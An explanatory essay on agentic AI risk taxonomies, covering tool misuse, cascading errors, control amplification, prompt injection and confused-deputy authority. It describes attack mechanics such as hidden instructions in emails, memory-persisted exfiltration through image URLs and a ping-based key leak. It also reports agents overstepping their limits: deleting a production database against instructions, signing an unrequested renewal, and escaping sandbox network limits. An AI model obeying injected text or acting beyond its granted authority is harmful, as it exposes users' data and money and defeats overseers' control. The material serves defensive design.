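# Taxonomy of agentic AI risks: tool misuse, cascading action chains and unintended control amplification

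## What an agentic system is made of

An agentic AI system is a language model together with the software, tools, data and permissions that let it plan and act over several steps. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. Once developers connect it to a mail account, a file store or a command line, its output can trigger actions such as sending a message or deleting a folder. People use such systems to write software, browse the web, answer customers and compile research reports.

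Failures in agentic systems do not always start in the model, and several groups have tried to classify them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, proposes a taxonomy for business systems that includes tool misuse, cascading action chains and unintended control amplification. Whether these categories describe different failures depends on how the parts of a system fit together and who is in charge at each point.

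*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes an agent as hybrid software, part ordinary program and part AI model. The model reads the user's task, makes a plan and chooses actions. Memory holds knowledge and a record of earlier actions. Tools are the functions the agent uses to interact with its environment, meaning the web pages, files, databases and programs it works on. Some tools only retrieve information, while others take actions, such as writing a file or running a command. The orchestrator sits between the model and the tools, turning a model's output into actions and deciding which model, agent or tool runs next.

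### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee in an accounts department types, "Find the March invoice from our paper supplier and file it." The system can search mail and save documents to a shared folder.

Other people made important choices before the employee typed anything. A developer wrote the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. An administrator connected the mail and folder tools and gave each a credential, the token or password that a service checks before carrying out a request. That credential may be the employee's own or belong to a service account for the whole department, and the employee may not know which. With the employee's own credential, the agent can read what the employee can read, but with a department account it can read a good deal more.

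Many developers make these connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to external tools and data that Anthropic released in late 2024. In MCP, the application that runs the model is called the host. It connects to servers that offer tools, enforces security policies and requests consent. When they announced the July 2026 version, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The figure is their own and counts downloads rather than users, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

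The orchestrator now builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, the employee's request, anything relevant from memory, and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the parameters it accepts. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request with parameters that software carries out. Here it would name the mail search tool and give the supplier and the month. A sample call in Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* is about as simple, with a tool called "search" and one argument, the word "otters". The model has chosen the step, but nothing has happened in the mailbox yet and no permission has been used.

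Next, the orchestrator reads the call and decides whether to pass it on. It can check that the tool exists and that the parameters make sense, and it can stop to ask the employee. The Model Context Protocol guidance on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but developers can design the interaction as they like. A system that files a thousand invoices overnight with nobody watching can therefore still conform to the protocol.

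The mail server then runs the search with whatever credential the request carries. The protocol is stricter at this step, requiring servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. But a valid credential shows only that the caller may search this mailbox, not whether the employee asked for the search, the model made it by mistake or a stranger suggested it.

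The server returns a tool result, here the text of three emails, and the orchestrator adds it to the prompt. This is the first text in the loop that neither the employee nor the developer wrote. The model picks the right email and produces a second call to save the attachment in the shared folder. Unlike the first call, which only retrieved data, this one makes a change, and it may use a different credential. If the folder server splits the job into stages, it may return an identifier for the unfinished upload, which the model has to repeat in its next call because the current version of MCP keeps no session between calls. According to the guidance, servers that require a login should therefore check the caller's authorization each time and never treat possession of the identifier as proof of a right to use it.

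The loop ends when the model's output marks the work as done, or when it reaches a limit the developer set, such as a maximum number of rounds. As it finishes, the system may write to memory, for instance to record the address this supplier bills from. Kim and colleagues distinguish memory that lasts for one session from memory that persists across sessions. Persistent memory will also be included in next month's prompt, so a wrong entry can remain in use after the request that produced it has ended.

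The employee made one decision, and the model chose every step after that, using authority an administrator had granted perhaps months earlier. How an agent should identify itself in such an arrangement is still being worked out. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for businesses among the protocol's priorities for coming releases.

### Who chooses the next step

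*Building effective agents* (December 2024), by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, divides agentic systems into workflows and agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow code paths that a developer set in advance, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. Not everyone uses these definitions. The programmer Simon Willison, in a commentary on the post also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who talk about agents assume everyone else shares their definition.

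In a workflow version of the invoice job, code might search the mailbox, then a model would pick out the right email and read the date, and code would save the attachment in that month's folder. The model can pick the wrong email, but it cannot forward the invoice, because the code has no step for that. Before the system runs, a developer can list everything it could do. In the version where the model chooses the steps, it can take any sequence of actions that the available tools allow, and nobody can list them all.

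NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, the system that Ghosh and colleagues tested, is a real product with a rigid design. A user uploads documents and asks a question; the system breaks the question into searches, summarizes what it finds, refines the summary and formats a report. The steps run in a fixed order, the loops repeat a set number of times, and no model decides whether to use a tool. Ghosh and colleagues chose it partly because this design let them trace an attack without the system changing course. Their measurements therefore come from what Schluntz and Zhang would call a workflow, and may not apply to agents that pick their own tools.

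Kim and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree, ranging from a plain chatbot through developer-defined workflows to workflows that the model defines as it goes. They expect systems to become harder to secure across this range, because each added freedom gives an attacker more to redirect. Schluntz and Zhang also warn that autonomy raises costs and can let errors compound, and they advise developers to use the simplest design that works.

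A developer can also divide the work among several models. Kim and colleagues describe planners, which break a task into steps, and actors, which carry out the steps. One model often does both. In a multi-agent system, several specialized agents share the task. One might read the mail, another check the amount against the purchase order, and a third save the file. A model can also act as an orchestrator, which splits up the task and assigns pieces to the others.

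Dividing the work between agents clearly improves security if the permissions are divided too, because the agent that reads mail from strangers then does not need permission to write to the folder. However, the filing agent may never see the employee's request. It works from the reading agent's message, which it must largely trust.

### Instructions hidden in data

The supplier's email came from outside the system, but the model processed it in the same way as all its other input. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows them. For example, an attacker could add a line of white text at the bottom of an invoice, instructing the agent to send the last ten invoices to a certain address. The attacker needs no access to the system other than being able to send it an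 email.

David C, a senior researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) why prompt injection is so hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. The fix is to send the program's command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. This works because databases already handle commands and values differently.

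A language model has no such division. It receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. Developers can put labels around the email and train the model to disregard orders inside them. But the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and the training produces only a tendency to disregard the orders. Even a strong tendency is not a boundary like the database's, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close the gap completely. His argument is based on how current models work. It is not a proof, and it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed.

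David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its requester and is led to use it for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model may be able to use every tool it can call. Designers should therefore put limits on those tools in ordinary code outside the model. David C also passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing someone's content should drop to that person's privileges.

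Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice job halfway. After reading the supplier's email, the model would have only the supplier's privileges, which don't include saving files in the accounts folder. Some other part would have to do the filing, perhaps fixed code or an employee who clicks to approve. The rule protects the folder, but it takes away some of the freedom that made the agent attractive.

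Kim and colleagues list a separate attack in which the planted content contains only false data and no instructions, such as an invoice with a changed bank account number. Even a model that perfectly distinguished instructions from data would copy the number.

### Safety, security, harm and risk

The changed account number is an attack, while an invoice in the wrong folder may be a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues use "safety" as the umbrella term for preventing or mitigating unacceptable outcomes to people, organizations or society, whether caused by an accident or an attack. "Security" is narrower and means protecting the system and its assets against adversaries. It covers confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity and non-repudiation (records that prevent anyone from later denying an action).

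Harm is the negative impact once it has happened, such as lost money or exposed private data. A threat is an adversary's goal. Hazard is a broader term for any source of possible harm in the workflow, and Ghosh and colleagues include coordination errors between components, which involve no adversary. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, given a hazard or a threat, and it depends on the context and the controls in place. The same mail-reading agent can therefore carry a much smaller risk in a firm that confirms each payment by telephone than in one that does not.

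In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment and a family event because it is optimizing for productivity. This is a safety failure but not a security failure, since no attacker was involved and the agent was authorized to edit the calendar. In another, an agent follows instructions in a web page's text to transfer funds, which is a security failure that harms the user.

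Ghosh and colleagues soon drop the distinction. After showing that security failures can hurt users, they say they will use the two terms interchangeably. That is reasonable for counting harms but less helpful for someone who has to fix the system, because a defence against intruders would not prevent the cancelled appointment.

### What a risk taxonomy is for

Organizations use a risk taxonomy to decide which tests to run, which controls to install and how to label incidents. Ghosh and colleagues use theirs to decide which tests to run. They matched 22 attack scenarios to risk categories to see which categories their tests covered.

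The difficulty is that one incident has several sides to sort it by. Andrea Politano separates them in Safety Margins' *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (2026), part of a newsletter series on operational risk that draws on the practice of financial institutions. The cause is the weakness or trigger that starts the sequence. The event is what the agent observably did wrong, or failed to do. The impact is the consequence for the business or its customers. Three invented incidents in an accounts department show how the labels come apart:

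| Incident | Cause | Event | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email leads the agent to send old invoices to a stranger | Indirect prompt injection | Data exfiltration | Privacy breach |
| The model picks a wrong address and sends old invoices to a stranger | Model error | Data exfiltration | Privacy breach |
| Hidden text in an email leads the agent to pay a false invoice | Indirect prompt injection | Unauthorized execution | Financial loss |

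A tester who plants hidden text in sample emails is testing for a cause, and may find the first and third incidents but will probably miss the second. A rule that blocks mail to unknown addresses targets the event, so it stops the first two incidents whatever caused them. A board that wants to know where the company loses money will sort incidents by impact. Politano assigns ownership in much the same way: engineers and security staff own the causes, the business lines own the events, and senior management and the board decide how much risk to accept.

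Politano allows an incident several causes but requires a single primary event, so that no loss is counted twice. Choosing that event is harder than it looks, because the distinction between "unauthorized execution" and "autonomous policy violation" depends on whether an outside attacker redirected the agent. Whoever labels the event therefore has to know its cause already. If the logs do not show why an agent made a payment, the labeler cannot use this rule to choose between the two.

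Authors also disagree on whether a given term names a trigger or a risk. Politano mentions tool misuse alongside prompt injection as something that can trigger an event, whereas Ghosh and colleagues list it as a risk in its own right and describe it by what the agent does with the tool. Two companies that both report a rise in tool misuse could therefore be counting different things.

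## Conceptual analysis: how interactions create risks that no single model has

Tool misuse requires a tool, so testing a language model on its own cannot reveal it, under any definition. Several authors argue more generally that the model alone does not determine how much risk there is. A model's request to delete a folder is only text in a chat window, but the same request from the same model deletes the folder in a system with a file tool and the right credential.

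In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument about misuse by people. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open a link. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies to accidents and prompt injection, though less strongly, and they allow exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted many of their points but objected to the blanket claim because some safety measures work best inside the model. The two positions are compatible, since a model that follows fewer planted instructions makes any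 system around it safer, but the safety of that system can't be judged from the model alone.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, extend the argument to accidents and to the people around the system. They call safety an emergent property of the whole deployment, meaning it arises from how the parts work together. For example, a company may require a human to review an agent's proposals but give the reviewer too little time, evidence or authority to reject them. The model and the review requirement have not changed, but the system is less safe. The article is a perspective piece with a framework but no measurements, so it supports the claim that such failures can happen but provides little evidence of how often they do.

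### Three routes from component to system

Ghosh and colleagues describe three ways that joining a model to other parts creates risk. The combination can produce risks that none of the parts had alone. Faults in the model can grow into harm across the system. Behaviour that is harmless in a model by itself can also become harmful inside a workflow.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac computers that combined several ordinary features. The app could read web pages and documents, save information about the user in a feature called Memories, and display images. An attacker planted instructions in a page, and the app stored them in Memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server,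 with the user's text written into the image's address. This attack relied on Memories to carry the instructions into later conversations and on image loading to send the text out. It also relied on a weakness in the model, which followed the planted instructions, but testing the model alone would not have revealed that the instructions could persist, because Memories was part of the app.

A model's mistake can do more harm when the model can act on it. Language models that write code sometimes name software packages that do not exist, and Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under the names that models often invent. If a chatbot suggests one of these packages, a programmer who looks it up before installing it may catch the mistake. A coding agent can install and run the package without waiting for anyone to check it, which gives the attacker's code whatever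 access the agent has. Kasneci and Kasneci call this growth in the effect of the same mistake "action amplification".

Harmless behaviour can become harmful when a model can act on what it notices. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. A chatbot that pointed this out would be helpful, but the agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can continue its work. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount may be within the limit, so every component permits the payment. However, renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI contrasts the agent with an employee, who would recognize a new commitment and ask a manager, and with conventional software, which would stop because its rules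 don't cover renewals. The agent may instead infer that renewing supports its task.

Ghosh and colleagues consider this last route particularly important and often overlooked. However, their example of "benign errors" blurs it, because an invented package name could also seem like a benign error until something installs it. Testing the model alone for factual accuracy would flag the invented package name, although it would not reveal the damage. The same test would find nothing wrong with noticing a lapsing subscription. Better testing of the model would not help, because the fault lies in how the behaviour combines with the agent's authority.

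### Compared with a failure of a single model

| | Failure of a single model | Failure of an agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| What a tester examines | A prompt and the response to it | A whole run, with its tools, permissions, data and memory |
| Where harm appears | In what somebody believes or does after reading the text | In a mailbox, a database, a bank account or a contract |
| Who can notice | The person reading the answer | Often only someone who checks the logs or runs into the effect |
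| Whether it can be undone | Often, by discarding the answer | Sometimes, but nobody can recall a disclosed file |

The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. If a person takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice, discarding the answer does not undo the harm. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that chat systems and agents share many risks and that agents mainly make them more severe. Their example is prompt injection, which may produce misleading text in a chat but can make an agent run unauthorized code or send out private data.

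Failures are harder to notice in an agentic system partly because the steps depend on each other. Ghosh and colleagues point out that these dependencies can hide the root cause of a failure and make the failure difficult to reproduce. People using the system may also stop checking for failures. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that each satisfactory use makes people rely on a system a little more, whether or not that reliance is justified, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct this. They present this as a hypothesis, illustrated with a schematic curve rather than supported by data.

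In discussing how to undo harm, OpenAI proposes a useful measure called the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For example, an agent might read customer cases and draft replies that a person must approve. The agent cannot send a harmful reply on its own, but it has already read the sensitive records, and the approval step does not prevent it from disclosing them by some other permitted path.

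### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Suppose the accounts department's agent can read past invoices, read emails from anyone, and send emails. A hidden line in a stranger's email asking for the last ten invoices is then enough to make the agent send them out. Every tool worked as described, and no component malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

The leak requires all three abilities, so removing any one of them prevents it, even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads. If the agent cannot read past invoices, it may still obey the stranger, but it has nothing to send. If it reads only text written inside the company, it never receives the stranger's instruction. If it cannot send anything outside the company, it may collect the invoices into a draft, but the draft stays inside.

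*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the combination. Willison prefers removing one of the abilities rather than filtering out attacks, because nobody knows how to build a completely reliable filter. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and Willison considers 95% a failing grade in web security. He also warns that users can assemble the trifecta without noticing. A single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, had all three abilities. It could read public comments that anyone can post, read private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code.

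Blocking every way an agent could send data out is hard. Willison counts loading an image, or even showing a link for the user to click, as external communication. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, mistakenly let the ping command run without it. Ping checks whether another computer responds, and it first looks up that computer's name to find it. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read a password-like key and put it in the name, so that the lookup would send the key to the attacker's server.

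Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the trifecta into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an article on a report by the security organization OWASP, describes the rule as a budget of two out of Willison's three properties. This is nearly right, but Meta widened two of the properties to include access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and making changes as well as sending messages. Its rule therefore also covers attacks that try to make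 the agent delete something.

Meta uses an email assistant to show how each combination limits what an agent can do. With only B and C, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it cannot handle a first enquiry from a new customer. With A and C, it can read and send anything but has no access to real private data. With A and B, it reads the whole inbox but can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most offices would probably choose A and B, and much of the protection would then depend on how carefully the person checks. Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings.

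The phrase "within one session" matters because Meta allows an agent to start again with a fresh context window, the text available to the model. The attack on ChatGPT's Memories shows that a planted instruction can survive such a restart if the system saved it. A designer who relies on new sessions therefore has to treat saved memory as untrusted input or clear it.

### What the two rules leave out

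Willison's rule addresses data theft, but a planted instruction could also do damage without any information leaving the company, such as by making an agent delete the invoices or pay a false one. Meta's wider wording covers these cases when the agent has all three properties. It still permits an agent with A and C but no sensitive access to read a hostile page and act on it, for instance by filling in forms on other websites. Meta acknowledges that the rule targets the most serious consequences of prompt injection and does not deal with spam or with misinformation in an agent's answers.

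The rule's bigger omission is plain error. Help Net Security recounts a 2025 case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions to change nothing. The failure involved no attacker or untrustworthy input, so a rule that removes such input would not have prevented it. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems, provided it reads only trusted data. The invoice agent that renews a subscription could satisfy the rule in the same way. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the permissions its task needs.

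According to Help Net Security's summary, OWASP's report concludes from the Replit case that safety and security teams should work together, because the permissions that let the assistant delete the database by mistake would also have let an attacker delete it. This is a good argument for limiting permissions, but not for filtering hostile text, because the Replit case involved none.

### Is any of this new?

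An engineer might object that all of this is ordinary systems safety and computer security under a new name. Kasneci and Kasneci take their central idea from systems safety, citing Leveson (2016), who treats accidents as the result of interactions among technical, human and organizational parts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) matches nearly every major component of an agent to a part of a classic operating system. It finds that in many popular agents the model, tools, memory and file access share one zone of trust, whereas operating systems keep such components separate.

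The best evidence for the objection is a set of eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* maps each attack to the established security principles it breaks. In the paper's summary table, all eleven break secure information flow, the rule that sensitive data must not reach places not authorized to receive it. Six also break least privilege, and the paper's text counts the ChatGPT memory attack as a seventh. Three break complete mediation, the rule that every request must pass a check that nothing can bypass.

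The paper applies the same analysis to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with limited network access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages, which they used to message each other and reach the internet. Mediation was incomplete because the limits on the agents' direct connections did not apply to requests the service made for them. The old principle explains the failure even though no outside attacker directed the agents.

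Security researchers chose these cases and explained them after the fact. Their explanations show that the old vocabulary fits, but not whether a developer could have applied the principles in advance without making the agent useless. The reply to the objection is stronger on that question.

Part of the reply is that, in Help Net Security's account, a hostile sentence in a calendar invitation can carry the same authority as an operator's instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) accepts a comparison with browsers, which have run code from strangers for decades, but explains its limits. A browser usually knows which address a script came from, and it confines the script with rules set partly by the site's owner. An agent can seldom tell reliably where an instruction came from, and nobody has decided in advance which outside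 instructions it may follow. The paper discusses the same eleven attacks as the later one and shares several authors with it, so the two are not independent evidence.

An agent can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe an agent that a user asks to summarize one issue in a software project. The agent finds that this issue depends on another and sensibly summarizes both. It changed its task because of something it read, as happens in a prompt injection. The two cases differ in who wrote the text and how much the task changed.

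The maker of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent chooses its steps at run time, so the right permissions depend on the request. If a user types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and should have no other access. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. But by then it has read a page that strangers may have edited, and that text could influence any attempt to work out the new permissions. Clearing everything the agent has read would be safe, but the agent would also lose track of its task.

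A second language model could set or enforce the permissions, but this brings back the original weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard that is right 99% of the time leaves an attacker 1% to exploit. Information flow control tracks data by attaching labels to it, such as "private" or "from a stranger", and keeps data with certain labels from reaching certain destinations. But when a model combines a payroll file with a stranger's email, nobody can yet tell which input shaped which part of the output, so the output has to carry both labels. After enough steps, all the data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

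The objection is right about why these systems fail and how to limit the damage. Fixed limits outside the model work regardless of the model's reasoning, and many of the attacked products lacked them. But someone still has to decide what the limits should be, and the reply is right that this has become much harder. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends the firm controls that network engineers use but finds them insufficient alone, because whether an action is appropriate often depends on meaning that a static rule cannot express. For example, an approved vendor list and a spending limit would both have allowed the subscription renewal. Stopping it would have required someone to specify that processing invoices does not include signing contracts, and there is still no reliable way to derive such limits from a request in ordinary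 language.

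## Tool misuse, cascading action chains and control amplification defined

Ghosh and colleagues name tool misuse, cascading action chains and unintended control amplification in their abstract, but define only tool misuse in the body of the paper. They call it "the adversarial or unsafe invocation of legitimate tool functionality", which includes calls that an attacker has manipulated to send out data or run malicious code.

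The paper has no entries for the other two terms, only for related risks. The closest to a cascading action chain is "tool chaining risks", which it lists as a high-impact risk but doesn't explain. Two entries are close to control amplification. One is "Agent permissions manipulation / privilege compromise", another high-impact risk without a definition. The other is "excessive agency (perm bypass via chains)", which appears in a table near the end of the paper with the note "Different auth models chained". This probably describes an agent that passes through several tools, each with its own way of checking permissions, and ends up doing something that no single check would have allowed, but the note is too short to confirm that reading.

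Even the entries on tool misuse aren't quite consistent. One table lists it among the low-impact risks, while another lists it as high severity and includes prompt injection under it.

Anyone who wants to use the three terms therefore has to piece definitions together from several papers. The following is one reading of the published definitions, not a standard:

- Tool misuse is an unsafe or unwanted use of a tool that the agent was allowed to use, whether an attacker or an error caused it.
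- A cascading action chain is a sequence in which one step's error or corrupted output becomes the next step's input, so that harm spreads or grows.
- Control amplification is a gain in effective authority. The agent, or whoever influences it, can cause effects beyond what anyone granted to the person it acts for.

An invoice assistant illustrates the differences. It reads invoices from a mailbox, records the details, compares them with purchase orders and calls a payment tool. The employee who uses it may pay invoices of up to 500 euros, but the assistant pays through a service account with a limit of 50,000 euros, because managers with higher limits use it too.

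### Tool misuse

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to include a 200-euro printing invoice in Friday's payments. The assistant uses the wrong tool if it sends an instant payment instead. It gets a parameter wrong if it enters 20 euros, and it gets the target wrong if it pays another printing company with a similar name.

Ghosh and colleagues list "tool selection errors" and "function call misparameterization" as risks separate from tool misuse. This distinction helps engineers who test for each kind of error, but the results look much the same to someone sorting incidents, because the agent used a permitted tool and did something nobody wanted. The wider definition therefore includes both kinds of error. It excludes choices that only make the job slower, which Ghosh and colleagues call "action inefficiency".

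Timing errors are harder to spot. Suppose the assistant pays the 200 euros on Monday. On Tuesday it receives a reminder that the printer sent before the money arrived, and it pays again without checking the payment log. The two calls are identical, with the right supplier, the right amount and a valid invoice number. The second is wrong only because the first has already gone through.

An attacker can also repurpose a legitimate tool. John Sotiropoulos, who helps lead OWASP's Top 10 list of security risks for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025), gives an example in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). A tool accepts commands in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker writes an input that makes the agent treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the summary and the affected data outside the company, and every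 call stays within policy.

Sotiropoulos counts the whole sequence as tool misuse, and Microsoft's summary of the OWASP list also includes "unsafe chaining" under that heading. Judging each call separately is more useful, because a category that also covered harmful sequences would include most cascades. The deletion in this example would still count as misuse, since deleting valid records is wrong whatever the agent does next.

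A call is tool misuse if it is wrong on its own, meaning that a reviewer would stop it after checking it against the employee's request, the company's payment procedures and the records the assistant was supposed to consult. The reviewer does not know how the earlier steps went and, for now, ignores whether the employee has enough authority. This reviewer would stop the second 200-euro payment because the payment log shows the first.

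### Cascading action chains

Now suppose a Danish supplier sends an invoice for 300 kroner, about 40 euros. The currency appears only in small print at the top, and the assistant records the amount as 300 euros. The purchase order says "300" without a currency, so the next step reports a match. The payment step sends 300 euros, which is within the employee's limit. A budgeting step then finds that the department has spent too much with this supplier and cancels the next order. The assistant also saves a note that the supplier bills in euros, so it will probably make the same mistake with next month's invoice.

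The chain starts with a corrupted output, which came from a misreading here but could also come from a faulty tool or an attacker. OWASP also separates a fault from its spread. According to *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI, OWASP's entry on cascading failures covers the propagation and amplification of faults "rather than their origin".

A wrong record does little harm until a later step accepts it. The record lists "300 EUR" with no sign that the currency was hard to read, so nothing in it would prompt the payment step to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the models, which tend to treat upstream output as reliable and are generally not trained to question the authority behind a prompt. Adversa AI adds that agents communicate in ordinary language, so one agent's malformed output easily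 becomes another's malformed input. A conventional program that requires a currency code in a fixed field would often reject a record without one, whereas a language model is more likely to guess the missing code.

The damage becomes lasting when a step is hard to undo. Before the payment, an employee could have corrected the record in seconds. Afterwards, the company has to ask the supplier to return about 260 euros and restore the cancelled order, which may already have gone to someone else.

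Definitions differ on whether a cascade needs several agents. Sotiropoulos describes it as a single corrupted output that triggers harm across agents. In his example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, and defensive agents accept the alert and start shutting systems down. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for organizations that govern agents, describes a cascade more broadly as inaccurate information that goes uncorrected and leads to further errors. This definition fits the invoice assistant better, because one model could carry out all of its steps and the same mistake would still spread.

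A harm results from a cascade if correcting an upstream output, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented it. If the record had said "300 DKK", the payment, the budget and the saved note would all have been right. The double payment was not a cascade by this test. The assistant read the invoice correctly, the reminder was accurate when the printer sent it, and the log was right, so there was no upstream output to correct.

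Two conditions keep the test from applying to almost every failure. The corrected item must be the output of a step in the system, because changing an early enough event would prevent almost any failure. At least one later step must also have accepted that output and acted on it. A tester would have to repeat the corrected run several times because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, an agentic system can respond differently to identical inputs.

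Whether the 300-euro payment was also tool misuse depends on which documents the payment step was supposed to consult. A reviewer who saw only the record and the purchase order would let the payment through, but one who opened the original invoice would stop it. If the company's procedure requires checking the original before every payment, the call was misuse as well as part of a cascade. If the procedure relies on the record, the fault lies in the earlier step. Similarly, if a fraudster has changed only the bank account number on an invoice, the payment is wrong on its own only if the company keeps a list of its suppliers' accounts and expects the assistant to check it.

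### Control amplification

The same employee, who has a payment limit of 500 euros, next asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice for 20,000 euros from a regular supplier. The assistant uses the right tool, account and amount, and no earlier step contains an error. The bank accepts the order because the service account may pay up to 50,000 euros. The company owed the money and may lose nothing, but the employee has caused a payment forty times their limit.

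The mechanism is much older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler kept statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

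Hardy considered several repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write a user's output into its own directory, but a user with legitimate access might want the output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code had been correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

According to Hardy, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use. The company added a command that let the compiler switch between them, but some of its programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize their holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only give one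 they already had.

The invoice assistant also has authority from two sources, the employee and the service account. With capabilities, the employee's request would carry permission to pay up to 500 euros, and the payment tool would accept only that permission for the request. This limit works only if the model cannot choose a larger permission. Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, so a programmer could have specified which authority each operation should use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that this is harder for agents because their decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, their authority comes through a chain of people, services and other agents, and a hostile request can arrive inside an email or document. A model that holds both permissions may therefore pick the wrong one, so ordinary code outside the model has to choose.

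#### Who is the requester?

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems, defines the confused deputy formally. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o, such as the right to pay more than 500 euros from the company's account. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

1. U does not have the privilege: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U).
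2. D has it: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r).

The 20,000-euro payment meets all four. It also fits the definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), in which U has to be the authenticated user who started the task. In that paper's example, a user without access to the personnel database asks for every employee's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), by contrast, a confused deputy is an agent that an attacker has manipulated through injected content. The payment would not count under that definition because there was no attacker.

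The most useful test for control amplification is whether the agent's action exceeds the authority of the person it acts for. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to pay the stranger 200 euros, the stranger has gained authority. But the employee could have made a payment of that size, so the theft is tool misuse without control amplification. Comparing the payment with the stranger's authority is also defensible, and it is closer to David C's advice that a model reading someone's content should drop to that person's privileges. However, almost every successful prompt injection that reaches a tool would then count as amplification, so the term would do little to distinguish one attack from another.

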